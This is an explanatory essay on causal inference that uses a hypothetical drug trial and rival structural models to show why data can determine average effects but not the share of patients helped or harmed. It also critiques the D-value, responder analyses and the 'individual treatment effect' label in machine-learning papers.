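# Non-identifiability and hidden assumptions in causal inference: telling what the data show from what the model assumes

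## What causal models claim and what data can settle

Causal inference is the study of what actions change, for example whether a drug cures people or a training programme gets them jobs. Data record only what happened, so every causal conclusion also depends on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. Enough data of the right kind can narrow some questions to one possible answer, but statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of the usual data can do so. Statistical software will often still print a number for such a quantity. Some assumption in the model determined that number, but the output looks the same as it would if the data supported it.

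A hypothetical drug trial raises both sorts of question. A coin toss decides who gets the drug, and 49% of treated patients recover, compared with 21% of untreated patients. The numbers come from Mueller and Pearl's *Personalized Decision Making* (2022). Dawid and Senn reuse them in their critical reply, *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023).

The trial shows that the drug raises the recovery rate by 28 percentage points, give or take sampling error.

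The trial provides little information about how many patients the drug harms, meaning those who would have recovered without it but fail to recover with it. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, calculate that the two recovery rates are compatible with any share of harmed patients from zero to 21%. The drug could help 28% of patients and harm none, or it could help 49% and harm 21%.

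### One patient, two outcomes

To state the harm question exactly, we define two potential outcomes for each patient: Y(1), the outcome if treated, and Y(0), the outcome if untreated. Each is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 if not. The individual effect, Y(1) − Y(0), can therefore only be +1 (the drug cures the patient), 0 (the drug makes no difference) or −1 (the drug stops a recovery that would have happened). Jerzy Neyman introduced potential outcomes in 1923 for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin extended them to observational studies in 1974, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) recount in *Causal Inference*, a comparison of the field's main frameworks.

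When a patient takes the drug, we observe Y(1) and can no longer observe Y(0). Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Nobody can *observe* both outcomes on the same unit (the emphasis is Holland's), and therefore nobody can observe the effect of the treatment on that unit. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme will never also have spent that year on the old one. Flicking a light switch up and down seems to reveal both outcomes, but our confidence in this rests on assuming that the bulb behaves now as it did a second ago. We lose that confidence if the light has been flickering all evening.

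Holland saw two ways round the problem. Laboratory scientists assume sameness: this piece of equipment would respond today as it did yesterday, or these two carefully prepared samples are interchangeable. Careful work can make such an assumption believable, though never certain. Patients in the running trial are plainly not interchangeable, since some treated patients recovered and others did not. That leaves what Holland called the statistical solution, which gives up on the individual and asks about the average:

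E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

This equation follows from the rule that the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means. The left side is about pairs of outcomes, which nobody ever sees together. The right side doesn't need pairs, because one group of patients can supply the first mean and a different group the second.

Not any two groups will do, however. If doctors give the drug mainly to the sickest patients, recovery among the treated understates what the drug would do for everyone. The coin toss removes this difficulty, because it makes treatment (X = 1 for treated, 0 for untreated) independent of both potential outcomes. So, for the treated arm:

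P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1) = 0.49

The first equality holds because a treated patient's observed outcome is Y(1), and the second because the coin flip is independent of Y(1). The same steps in the untreated arm give P(Y(0) = 1) = 0.21, and subtracting this from P(Y(1) = 1) gives an average effect of 0.28.

These two probabilities describe the marginal distributions of Y(1) and Y(0), each on its own. The harm question is about their joint distribution, which describes how the two outcomes go together in the same people. In *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, Wu and Wang (2026) point out that randomisation deals with confounding between treatment and outcome but leaves the dependence between the two potential outcomes unknown.

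Three assumptions sit underneath all this.

- **Consistency:** a person who receives a treatment shows the potential outcome defined for that treatment, which requires the treatment to be one well-defined thing.
- **No interference:** one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets treated, a condition that vaccines against infectious disease commonly break.
- **No unmeasured confounding:** among people with the same recorded characteristics, who gets treated is independent of the potential outcomes.

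A coin toss secures the absence of confounding. It does nothing for consistency or interference, which trials have to earn by design.

The average effect need not be the effect for any individual patient. In the running trial the average is 0.28, but each patient's effect is a whole number. Holland warned that for a particular unit the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

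Analysts often try to get closer to individual effects by splitting patients by age, sex or a blood test. This gives the conditional average effect, which is the mean of the individual effects among people who share the same measured characteristics. It is closer to a person's own effect than the overall average is, but effects can still differ among people in the same group. Wu and Wang describe two subgroups in each of which 40% would survive untreated and 60% would survive treated, so the conditional average effect is 20 points in both. The drug saves 20% of people and harms none in one subgroup, while in the other it saves 50% and kills 30%. A randomised trial in either subgroup would find the same survival rates of 40% and 60%.

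### The same trial as a structural causal model

Much of the literature on these questions uses a different formalism, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) define it in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, has four parts: the variables inside the model, background variables that the model does not explain, a function that sets each inside variable from its direct causes and the background, and a probability distribution over the background. For the running trial a coin sets X, and recovery follows

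Y = f(X, U)

where U stands for everything else about a patient that bears on recovery. An intervention replaces the equation for X with a constant and leaves f alone. Potential outcomes then drop out of the model: Y(1) is f(1, U) and Y(0) is f(0, U), with the same patient and so the same U in both.

U might contain genes, diet, the severity of the disease and how well the patient slept. Balke and Pearl (1994) showed in *Counterfactual Probabilities* that none of this detail matters when the cause and the outcome each have two values. Once U is fixed, f is a rule that assigns recovery or non-recovery to each of the two treatments. Only four such rules exist, so patients can be sorted into four groups according to the rule their U produces.

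| Response type | Y(0) | Y(1) | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never recovers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helped | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Harmed | 1 | 0 | −1 |

So a complete model of the trial, for present purposes, is four shares that add up to 1. Treated patients recover if they are of the "always" or "helped" type, and untreated patients recover if they are of the "always" or "harmed" type:

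always + helped = 0.49

always + harmed = 0.21

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the "always" share and leaves helped − harmed = 0.28. The average effect is the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. The trial determines that difference but not the two probabilities separately, because it gives only three equations for four unknown shares.

The model implicitly assumes that every patient has a definite response type, whether or not anyone can discover it, because the function f fully determines the outcome from X and U. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) explains that questions about what would have happened therefore always have an answer in Pearl's account, though often nobody knows enough to give it. The statistician Philip Dawid has questioned whether causal inference needs to assume a pair of potential outcomes for each patient at all.

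Dropping determinism does not by itself make the harm question easier. Watson and Beckers study models in which recovery stays partly random even after U is fixed. They prove that, without further restrictions, these models can generate exactly the same joint distributions of treatment and potential outcomes as the deterministic ones, so the range is still zero to 21%. Randomness in the mechanism can narrow that range only if we also assume something about the form it takes.

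### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which from lowest to highest are seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing covers associations in the data, such as whether people who take a drug recover more often. Doing covers interventions, such as what the recovery rate would be if everyone took the drug. Imagining covers the same person under a different history, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning* (2018) states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

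Bareinboim and colleagues give a case in which the answers at different levels differ greatly. A quarter of a population has natural resistance to a disease. A drug keeps resistant people alive and kills everyone else. Doctors tend to prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant people develop in this example.

- **Seeing:** 74% of people who took the drug survive, against 32% of those who did not. The drug looks excellent.
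- **Doing:** if everyone took it 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40%. The drug is on average a killer.
- **Imagining:** of those who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

Observation produces the survival rates for seeing, and a randomised trial would produce the ones for doing, but the 2% came from neither. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate it because they wrote every equation of the model themselves, including the ones that determine who has resistance and what the drug does to them. A researcher studying real patients doesn't have those equations.

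Doing and imagining are easy to confuse because both involve a "what if". Wang and colleagues borrow an example from an earlier textbook, in which someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin flip. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads has the same expected payoff as calling tails, so the effect of the intervention is zero. Yet given how this particular coin landed, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. Everyone in the example saw how the coin landed, but the equivalent in medicine is the patient's response type, which is hidden.

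Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a measure-theoretic sense, data from one level leave questions at the levels above undetermined. There are exceptions. For example, if no untreated patient in the example trial had recovered, the share harmed would have to be zero, because a harmed patient would by definition have recovered untreated.

The borders also depend slightly on who draws them. The average effect among people who actually took a treatment counts as imagining in Pearl's notation, because it refers to how treated people would have fared untreated. Wu and Wang classify it as doing, because it requires only the two marginal distributions within the treated group. A randomised trial identifies it under either classification. For checking a reported number, it is easier to use Wu and Wang's test of whether the quantity depends on each potential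 outcome separately or on how the two pair up within people. The average effect depends only on the marginals, while the probability of harm depends on the pairing.

### What "identified" means

A quantity is identified, under a stated set of assumptions, if it has the same value in every model that satisfies those assumptions and produces the same distribution of data. In symbols, for any two admissible models M₁ and M₂ and a quantity Q:

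if P(data | M₁) = P(data | M₂), then Q(M₁) = Q(M₂)

Balke and Pearl imagine Ann and Bob, who are invited to the same parties. When Ann goes, Bob goes 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight neither came. Would Bob have come if Ann had? If he misses parties she attends only because of things like illness or a deadline, the answer is roughly 90%. But suppose he misses them only when he is angry with her, and that when he is angry he always does the opposite of what she does. Then, because both stayed away tonight, he must not be angry, and he would certainly have come. Both explanations fit the attendance record, so the record does not identify the answer without more knowledge of Bob.

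Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, state the definition in a form that works for any kind of problem. It uses two functions on the set of all models under consideration. The function λ maps each model to what an observer would learn from it, and θ maps each model to what the observer wants to know. If θ takes the same value for every model that λ maps to a given observation, then θ is identified at that observation. If θ takes more than one value across those models, the set of those values is the identified range (Basse and Bojinov say "identification region").

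In the running trial, a model is a list of four shares, and λ returns two sums, always + helped and always + harmed. For the average effect, θ is helped − harmed, which is the difference between the two sums, so every model that fits the trial gives 0.28. For harm, θ is the "harmed" share alone, which λ does not determine. Whether the data determine θ depends on the initial set of models. Assumptions that exclude some of those models can narrow the range of possible θ values, even to a single value, without new data.

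Estimation is a separate problem from identification. By 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Basse and Bojinov credit with the term "identifiability", was insisting on distinguishing the variability of finite samples from the limits that remain with infinitely many observations. In the example trial, the usual 95% interval for the average effect extends about 4 points either side of 28 with 1,000 patients in each arm, and about 0.4 points with 100,000. The extra patients also make the ends of the range for harm more precise, but the range still stretches from zero to 21%.

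Identifying a quantity doesn't guarantee a usable estimate of it. Maclaren and Nicholson, in *What can be estimated?* (2019), object to treating "identifiable" as a synonym for "estimable from data". A quantity can have a unique value for every data distribution and still change greatly when that distribution changes slightly, and real samples always differ slightly from the distribution they come from.

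The opposite failure is harder to spot because the output looks precise. A program that treats Y(1) and Y(0) as statistically independent will estimate the share harmed at 0.21 × 0.51, or 10.7%, and with 100,000 patients per arm it will report a margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. That margin correctly describes the sampling error if independence holds, but the true share could still be anywhere from zero to 21%.

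## Writing the question down exactly

The 10.7% figure is the chance that an untreated patient picked at random from the trial recovers and a separately picked treated patient doesn't. A large trial can establish this number without any assumption about how each person's outcomes with and without treatment are related. The figure is correct, but it doesn't answer the question about harm, and only labeling it "the share of patients harmed" makes it a claim about harm.

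Researchers can catch such a switch by writing down the estimand, the exact quantity the study aims to learn, before choosing a method. Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, treat this as the first step of a causal analysis. Suppose a school district randomises pupils to a new curriculum. It has to decide whether it wants to know the effect on these pupils this year or on similar pupils in later years, and whether luck on exam day counts as part of a pupil's outcome. Such choices can change the sign of the answer, and Bynum and colleagues found that two estimands can disagree about whether a treatment helped or hurt the same unit.

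### Four kinds of estimand

Once the estimand is in symbols, we can ask which distributions it depends on.

| What the estimand depends on | Example | What the analyst lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The marginal distributions only | The average effect in a randomised trial | Nothing, given enough patients |
| The joint distribution | The share harmed; the spread of individual effects | How the two outcomes pair up within people |
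| An outcome that mixes treatments | The outcome if treated, with blood pressure as it would have been if untreated | Any patient who could ever show that outcome |
| Marginals that confounding hides | The average effect when doctors choose who gets the drug | A fair comparison group |

The spread of individual effects looks like something a trial ought to reveal, since a trial reveals the spread of outcomes in each arm. But the variance of a difference contains a term for how the two parts move together:

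Var(Y(1) − Y(0)) = Var(Y(1)) + Var(Y(0)) − 2 Cov(Y(1), Y(0))

The two arms give us both variances but not the covariance. In our example trial, the standard deviation of the individual effects is 0.45 if the drug harms nobody and 0.79 if it harms 21%.

When researchers ask how much of a drug's effect runs through blood pressure, they need a mixed outcome, which is the outcome a patient would have if they took the drug but had the blood pressure they would have had without it. Y(1) is observed in patients who take the drug, and Y(0) in patients who don't. But unless the drug leaves blood pressure unchanged, nobody can take it and also have their untreated blood pressure, so no patient in any trial displays the mixed outcome.

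Confounding is a more ordinary obstacle, because a better experiment would remove it. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from machine learning. A membership inference attack is a method for guessing whether a document was in a model's training data. If memorisation means the effect of including the document on the attack's score, a developer can estimate the average effect by retraining the model many times, randomly choosing which documents to include. Outside auditors of a finished language model can't do that, so they often compare articles from before the training cutoff with articles from after it. These two sets differ in topic and style whether or not the model memorised anything.

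A small change in wording can move a question to a different row of the table. For example, the median outcome with treatment minus the median outcome without it depends only on the marginal distributions, while the median individual effect depends on the joint distribution. These two quantities can have opposite signs.

### The D-value

The best-documented case of an unidentified question answered by renaming began with a reasonable complaint that even a small effect can produce a tiny p-value if you recruit enough people. In *The p-Value You Can't Buy* (2016), Demidenko imagined a trial of a weight-loss drug with 10,000 people in each arm. The drug group ends up one pound lighter on average, and weights in each group have a standard deviation of 20 pounds. The p-value is 0.0002, but Demidenko doubted that anybody would buy the drug.

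Demidenko's replacement, the D-value, doesn't shrink with sample size. Draw one person at random from the drug group and one from the placebo group. The D-value is the chance that the person on the drug is heavier. If weights in both groups follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, then

D = Φ((mean on drug − mean on placebo) / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the weight-loss drug this is Φ(−1/28.3), or 0.486. As a description of how much the two groups overlap this is fine, and it makes the point that the drug barely does anything.

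Demidenko's interpretation of the D-value does not match the article's formula. Demidenko calls the D-value "the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment" in the abstract, and recommends it for personalised medicine. Demidenko also writes of another dataset, with a D-value of 0.48, that "Only 52% of individuals benefit from the treatment." In the notation used here, the formula is P(Yᵢ(1) > Yⱼ(0)), where i and j are different people, so it does not compare the same patient's outcomes with and without treatment.

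Demidenko's article became one of the most downloaded in *The American Statistician* over the next two years. In *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine*, Greenland, Fay and colleagues (2020) then explained its error. The proportion who get worse is P(Yᵢ(1) > Yᵢ(0)). The same i appears on both sides because saying that a drug made someone heavier means that the same person would have been lighter without it. If the drug takes exactly one pound off everybody, both groups look just as Demidenko described and the D-value is still 0.486, but nobody gets worse.

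In general, the D-value equals the share harmed only if a person's two potential outcomes are statistically independent. A patient who would weigh 300 pounds on placebo would then be no more likely than anyone else to be heavy on the drug. Greenland and colleagues call this untenable because the patient has the same age, sex, genome and starting weight under either treatment.

If we assume that the pairs of weights follow a bivariate normal distribution, we can calculate how the share of people who get worse depends on the correlation between a person's two outcomes. The share is 48.6% at zero correlation, 45.5% at 0.9, 36.2% at 0.99, and zero at 1. So the D-value is not a terrible guess unless the correlation is very high, but we would expect a very high correlation for body weight. We also can't check from the trial whether the pairs are normally distributed.

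### Hand's paradox

Without that shape the D-value can point the wrong way altogether. Greenland and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. Higher scores are worse. Untreated, a third of patients would score 2, a third 4 and a third 6. Treated, a third would score 1, a third 3 and a third 5. Of the nine ways to draw one treated and one untreated score, the treated score is higher in three (3 against 2, 5 against 2, and 5 against 4), so the D-value is 1/3. Here are three ways in which the scores could pair up within patients:

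| Untreated score → treated score | Average effect | D-value | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2→1, 4→3, 6→5 | −1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| All nine combinations equally common | −1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2→3, 4→5, 6→1 | −1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A randomised trial would produce the same data in all three cases. In the last row, the treatment looks better than the control by both the D-value and the average, yet it makes two of the three patients worse. This is Hand's paradox, which the statistician David Hand described in 1992. It occurs because the third patient gains 5 points while the other two lose 1 each. The median score falls from 4 to 3, while the median individual effect is a rise of 1.

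Nor does the paradox need odd-looking distributions. Greenland and colleagues report that when both marginals are normal with equal spread, it remains possible whenever the two means lie less than 1.35 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to D-values between 0.17 and 0.83. Few drugs have effects larger than that. (The pairs themselves can't be bivariate normal in such a case, because then the direction always agrees.)

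The sign reversal cannot occur in the running trial, because its outcome has only two values. The chance that a random treated patient does better than a random untreated one is 0.49 × 0.79, or 38.7%, and the chance of the reverse is 10.7%. The difference is 28 points, which equals the share of patients helped minus the share harmed. However, 38.7% can still be far from the share helped, and 10.7% can be far from the share harmed.

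The same problem arises when trials use the win ratio to combine several outcomes, a measure which appears in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Analysts pair treated patients with controls and compare who died first. If neither died, they compare strokes, and then hospital stays. The win ratio is the number of pairs in which the treated patient did better, divided by the number in which the control did. Even and Josse (2025), in *Rethinking the Win Ratio*, point out that pairing every treated patient with every control estimates a quantity about two random patients, which can favour a treatment that helps only a minority.

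Even and Josse propose pairing each treated patient with a control who has similar recorded characteristics. In a trial of tranexamic acid for brain injury with over 12,000 patients, this gave a statistically significant result where the traditional methods did not. They call their measure individual-level, which goes too far, since the comparison still involves two people. In a more careful follow-up, *Preference-based Conditional Treatment Effects and Policy Learning*, Parnas, Even and colleagues (2026) give the matched comparison its own name and present it as a proxy for the within-person quantity. They prove that the two are equal if the recorded characteristics include everything that could make one patient do better than another. They concede that this may be impossible in medicine, because unmeasured genetic factors could matter.

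### Individual effects that are really averages

In machine learning the renaming often happens in the definitions. Wen, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Generalization Risk Reduction for Data-Efficient Causal Effect Estimation*, a paper for the KDD data-mining conference of August 2025, introduce the "ground truth ITE for an individual with feature vector x". ITE stands for individual treatment effect. Their formula for it, in the notation used here, is

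τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x]

This is the conditional average effect. Wen and colleagues state that the causal effect is identifiable if there is no interference, there is no unmeasured confounding, and everyone has some chance of receiving either treatment. Those assumptions identify τ(x), but not Y(1) − Y(0) for any particular person.

This convention can mislead readers because the name also attaches to the accuracy scores, although specialists know what the formula means and the mathematics in such papers is usually unaffected. Wen and colleagues, following common practice, score a model by the squared distance between its predictions and τ(x), so a perfect score means that the model got every conditional average right. In Wu and Wang's two subgroups, a model that predicts a benefit of 20 points for every patient would get a perfect score, even though the drug harms nobody in one subgroup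 and kills 30% in the other.

Other work in the field correctly distinguishes the individual effect from the conditional average effect. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (2025) defines the individual effect as Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), notes that identifying it would require strong assumptions, and then uses the conditional average as the practical substitute. *State policy heterogeneity analyses* (2026) works through a linear model of the effects of laws on US states and finds that the two are equal only under restrictive conditions, including that no unmodelled variation remains in a state's outcomes.

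Confusing a named patient's effect with the conditional average also affects error bars. Oganisian (2025), in *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation*, explains that a Bayesian analysis of the patient's effect has to fill in that patient's missing outcome, whereas an analysis of the conditional average only has to estimate the parameters of two marginal distributions. The uncertainty about the patient's effect can be far larger. Filling in the missing outcome also requires a cross-world assumption, which relates outcomes under different treatments that no person can have together. Oganisian stresses that no trial could make such an assumption true by design. Yet the code for the two analyses looks much alike, and Oganisian reports seeing researchers present the output of one as the other in talks, papers and peer review.

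### Responders

Clinical trials have their own version, which is older and probably does more damage. *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) describes responder analysis, in which the analyst sorts every patient at the end of the trial into "responded" or "did not respond". The division is sometimes natural, as when an infection has or hasn't cleared, but often it is a cut-off on a continuous scale.

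The word "responded" suggests that the treatment caused the improvement. *A Standardized Perioperative Care Program and Postoperative Pain, Disability, and Knowledge* (2026) studied 70 patients who had back surgery in Erbil, Iraq. Under the heading of individual responsiveness, it reports that all 35 patients in the programme passed the threshold for pain relief. So did 23 of the 35 outside it. The study was not randomised, but if the two groups were otherwise comparable, roughly two-thirds of the programme's responders would have passed anyway.

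*Multidomain changes in clinical outcomes after 12 weeks of resistance-based exercise training* (2026) had no controls. It classifies 46% of its older participants as responders because a composite score rose by a set amount between two measurements. The responders started with worse scores for pain and quality of life. That might mean exercise helps people in pain, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, because people who happen to score badly one day tend to score better the next time, whatever they do in between.

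The statistician Stephen Senn has objected to such labels for more than twenty years, because one observation per patient can't separate a lasting response to a drug from ordinary day-to-day variation. Senn (2018), in *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, cites a trial in which 71 patients tried two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher dose. The other eight responded only to the lower dose, which makes little pharmacological sense if response is a fixed trait. Senn's explanation is that those patients had a better day when they took the lower dose. If the trial had compared two different drugs, researchers might have looked for a genetic explanation.

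The same mistake leads to claims about how few people a drug helps. If 60% of headache sufferers are free of pain two hours after paracetamol and 50% after a placebo, doctors would have to treat ten people to get one extra success. This is called the number needed to treat. Senn (2016), in *Painful dichotomies*, responded to a tweet that only 10% of people with tension headaches benefit from paracetamol by asking "how would they know?" The 60% might be the same people every time, or paracetamol might work for everybody on 60% of occasions.

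Even if we ignore day-to-day variation, the number needed to treat doesn't measure how many people a drug helps. Senn (2018), in *Personal perils*, discusses a trial of two ulcer drugs in which esomeprazole healed 92.1% of patients and pantoprazole healed 87.3%. The difference of 4.8 percentage points gives a number needed to treat of 21. But the share of patients who would heal on esomeprazole but not on pantoprazole could be anything from 4.8% to 12.7%, depending on how many would heal only on pantoprazole.

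A threshold can also make a uniform benefit look like a benefit for a few. Liu, Senn and Howard (2025), in *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, simulate an Alzheimer's trial in which the drug reduces every patient's decline by exactly half a point. They call anyone who declines by at least 0.75 points a "progressor". The share of progressors is about 15 percentage points lower on the drug (the averages and spread they state imply a gap closer to 22). A reader would naturally but wrongly conclude that the drug prevented progression in about one patient in seven and did nothing for the rest.

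Responder counts have a serious purpose. Half a point on a cognitive scale means little to a family, and the US regulator has encouraged companies to show changes that matter to individuals. Li, Schneider and Wang, replying to the Alzheimer's paper, argued that analyses of averages are not inherently superior and found it reassuring that different methods give similar percentage reductions. In *Response to letter to the editor* (2025), Liu, Senn and Howard answered that this agreement doesn't address their objection, which is that a trial giving each patient one treatment can't show which individuals benefited. They seem right. The difference in the share of patients who pass a threshold is a good estimand, and it depends only on the marginals, so a randomised trial identifies it. But it is a mistake to assume that the patients who passed are the ones the drug helped.

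It would help to run trials that give the same patient each treatment several times, as Senn recommends. For example, a patient could treat four headaches, two with paracetamol and two with placebo, in random order. This requires a condition that comes back and a drug whose effect wears off between rounds, so it can't answer questions such as whether a drug prevented a death.

### A test with subscripts

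All of these renamings show up in the notation when every outcome in the formula has a subscript for the person it belongs to. The reader can then check whether the same subscript appears under both treatments. In the running trial, harm is P(Yᵢ(1) = 0 and Yᵢ(0) = 1), where both outcomes belong to patient i. The formula behind the 10.7% is P(Yᵢ(1) = 0 and Yⱼ(0) = 1), which takes the second outcome from a different patient, j.

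A repeated subscript is not a problem if the formula splits into a separate term for each treatment, as the average effect does. Parnas and colleagues show that this works for any comparison of the form g(Y(1)) − g(Y(0)), where g is a function of a single outcome, and that other comparisons are in general not identifiable, even in a randomised trial. For example, whether Y(1) is greater than Y(0) can't be written in this form, though the difference Y(1) − Y(0) can. When a formula has this form, we still have to ask how people got the treatment, because the subscripts look the same whether a coin or a doctor decided who was treated.

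## Looking for a second model that fits the same data

Writing the estimand with subscripts shows that harm depends on how each patient's two outcomes pair up. To prove that the trial data don't determine this pairing, it is enough to find two models that satisfy all the stated assumptions and produce the same data distribution but give different values for the estimand. An identified quantity would have the same value in both. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, state this criterion as a corollary of the definition of identification and use it to prove that particular quantities are not identified.

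We have to fix the estimand, the data distribution and the assumptions before building any models. Both models must satisfy every assumption and match the data distribution exactly, because a large enough sample would let us distinguish models that only nearly match. If the second model breaks an assumption, it doesn't prove that the estimand is unidentifiable to someone who accepts that assumption, but it does show them that their answer depends on it.

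### Models A and B

For larger problems researchers have trained neural networks to search for a rival model, but the running trial needs only arithmetic. Here are two ways to fill in the shares of the four response types, with the recovery rates they imply:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always recovers | 21% | 0% |
| Never recovers | 51% | 30% |
| Helped | 28% | 49% |
| Harmed | 0% | 21% |
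| Recovery if treated (always + helped) | 49% | 49% |
| Recovery if untreated (always + harmed) | 21% | 21% |

Both models reproduce the trial's results but differ on the share of people harmed, so the trial does not identify that share. It does not identify the share helped either.

The models also differ in what they imply about individual patients. If an untreated patient recovered, then under model A they would also have recovered with the drug, while under model B the drug would have prevented the recovery. If a treated patient recovered, the chance that they would have recovered without the drug is 43% (21/49) under model A and zero under model B.

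We can turn model A into model B by swapping outcomes between patients. We take one patient who always recovers and one who never does, and exchange their outcomes under treatment. The first patient now recovers only if untreated, and so is harmed by treatment, while the second recovers only if treated, and so is helped. The swap changes neither the total number of recoveries under treatment nor anyone's outcome without treatment. If we repeat it until no "always" patients remain, we get model B.

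So a single number connects the two models. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn call it a "slack variable" and write it as ξ. It equals helped + harmed, the share of patients for whom treatment makes any difference. For the running trial, the four shares are:

helped = (ξ + 0.28) / 2

harmed = (ξ − 0.28) / 2

always = (0.70 − ξ) / 2

never = (1.30 − ξ) / 2

Model A has ξ = 0.28 and model B has ξ = 0.70. Every value between them also gives a model that fits the trial data, and any value outside that range makes one of the shares negative. The program that reported 10.7% harmed assumed that the two outcomes are independent, which amounts to setting ξ to about 0.494.

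### The sign flip

The same test works on structural equations with continuous variables. Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual Identifiability Beyond Global Monotonicity*, give a pair that differs only in a sign. Let X and U be independent, each with a standard normal distribution. In the first model

Y = U

and in the second

Y = sign(X) × U

where sign(X) is −1 if X is negative and +1 otherwise.

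In the first model, X does not affect Y for anyone. In the second, Y equals U for people with positive X and −U for people with negative X. Because the normal distribution is symmetric about zero, −U has the same distribution as U, so Y has a standard normal distribution at every value of X in both models. X and Y would therefore be independent in observational data from either model.

Experiments don't help. Setting X to a chosen value leaves U alone, so Y is still standard normal, and setting Y has no effect on X in either model. (We do need to count the sign of zero as +1. If it were 0, setting X to exactly 0 would make everyone's Y equal to 0 in the second model, and an experimenter could tell the two apart.)

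For a person with X = 1 and Y = 2, the first model gives Y = 2 had X been −1, while the second gives Y = −2. Changing X from −1 to 1 has no effect on anyone in the first model. In the second, it changes each person's Y by 2U, which has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 across the population.

Both models let us work out a person's U exactly from their X and Y, so an analyst who had fitted either one could report a counterfactual for each person with no margin of error. Tan and colleagues use the pair to show that recovering the error term exactly is not enough to identify counterfactuals.

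Bareinboim and colleagues give a version with binary variables, in which both models have a 50% survival rate with or without treatment. If a treated patient dies, one model implies that the patient would have died without treatment too, while the other implies that the patient would certainly have survived.

### How common rival models are

The causal hierarchy theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues, which concerns the levels of seeing, doing and imagining, shows that these pairs are typical. A higher level "collapses" to a lower one for a given true model if every structural causal model that matches the true one at the lower level also matches it at the higher level. The models for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being one of them.

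We can draw each list of four shares in the running trial as a point in a solid tetrahedron, with one corner for each response type. As Dawid and Senn point out, an experiment determines the pairing of outcomes only if one of the recovery rates is exactly 0% or 100%. The lists that meet this condition all lie on four of the tetrahedron's six edges. Edges have no volume, so a point picked at random from the solid has zero probability of landing on one.

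The general proof uses much the same swap that turns model A into model B. It takes two settings of the background variables that give different values for some potential outcome and exchanges those values with a small probability. This changes how outcomes pair up without changing the result of any experiment.

The phrase "almost all" refers to volume in a space of conceivable models, and real systems need not be a random sample from that space. Bareinboim and colleagues' example of a collapse is a model in which Y simply copies X, and engineers routinely build devices that work this way. The theorem also guarantees only that some question at the higher level stays open, which may not be the one we care about, and the disagreement between models may be small. In one of their examples, a rival model changes the probability that a patient would survive both with and without high blood pressure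 by only half a percentage point.

Above all, the theorem compares the true model with *every* structural causal model on the same variables, before any causal assumption has ruled some out. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since much of the field consists of finding assumptions that exclude the rival models. Such an assumption can be reasonable even if it describes a set of measure zero. For example, a pharmacologist might have good reasons to believe that the drug harms nobody, even though this assumption restricts us to one face of the tetrahedron, which has no volume.

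Those reasons can't come entirely from the data. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove a version of the theorem that replaces volume with a topological notion of smallness. They conclude that no assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones can be verified statistically, even if we know the time order of all the variables.

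Suppose we assume that nobody recovers untreated, which would make harm impossible. A million untreated patients without a single recovery couldn't verify that the rate is exactly zero, though one recovery would refute it. Being unable to verify this assumption hardly matters, because the share harmed can't exceed the untreated recovery rate, which we would know to be tiny. It matters much more when we can't verify that the drug in the running trial harms nobody. Models with no harm and models with 21% harm produce identical data, so the trial provides no evidence either way.

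A huge number of models can fit the same data. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) considers systems in which one variable is a fair coin flip and each of the others copies one earlier variable, forming a tree. Every such tree produces all zeros half the time and all ones the other half. With ten variables there are a billion possible trees, and each implies a different set of results for setting individual variables to zero. Setting each variable to zero in turn, which takes ten experiments, would therefore reveal the tree. But Emadi also constructs systems whose counterfactuals remain undetermined after every experiment that sets variables to fixed values. In one such family with 20 variables, 1,024 different sets of counterfactual answers are still possible.

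### Proving that there is no rival

Failing to find a rival model doesn't prove that a quantity is identified, since we might have missed one. To prove that, we have to derive a formula for the quantity in terms of the data distribution, using only steps that hold in every model we allow. We did this on a small scale when we derived the 49% recovery rate from the coin toss.

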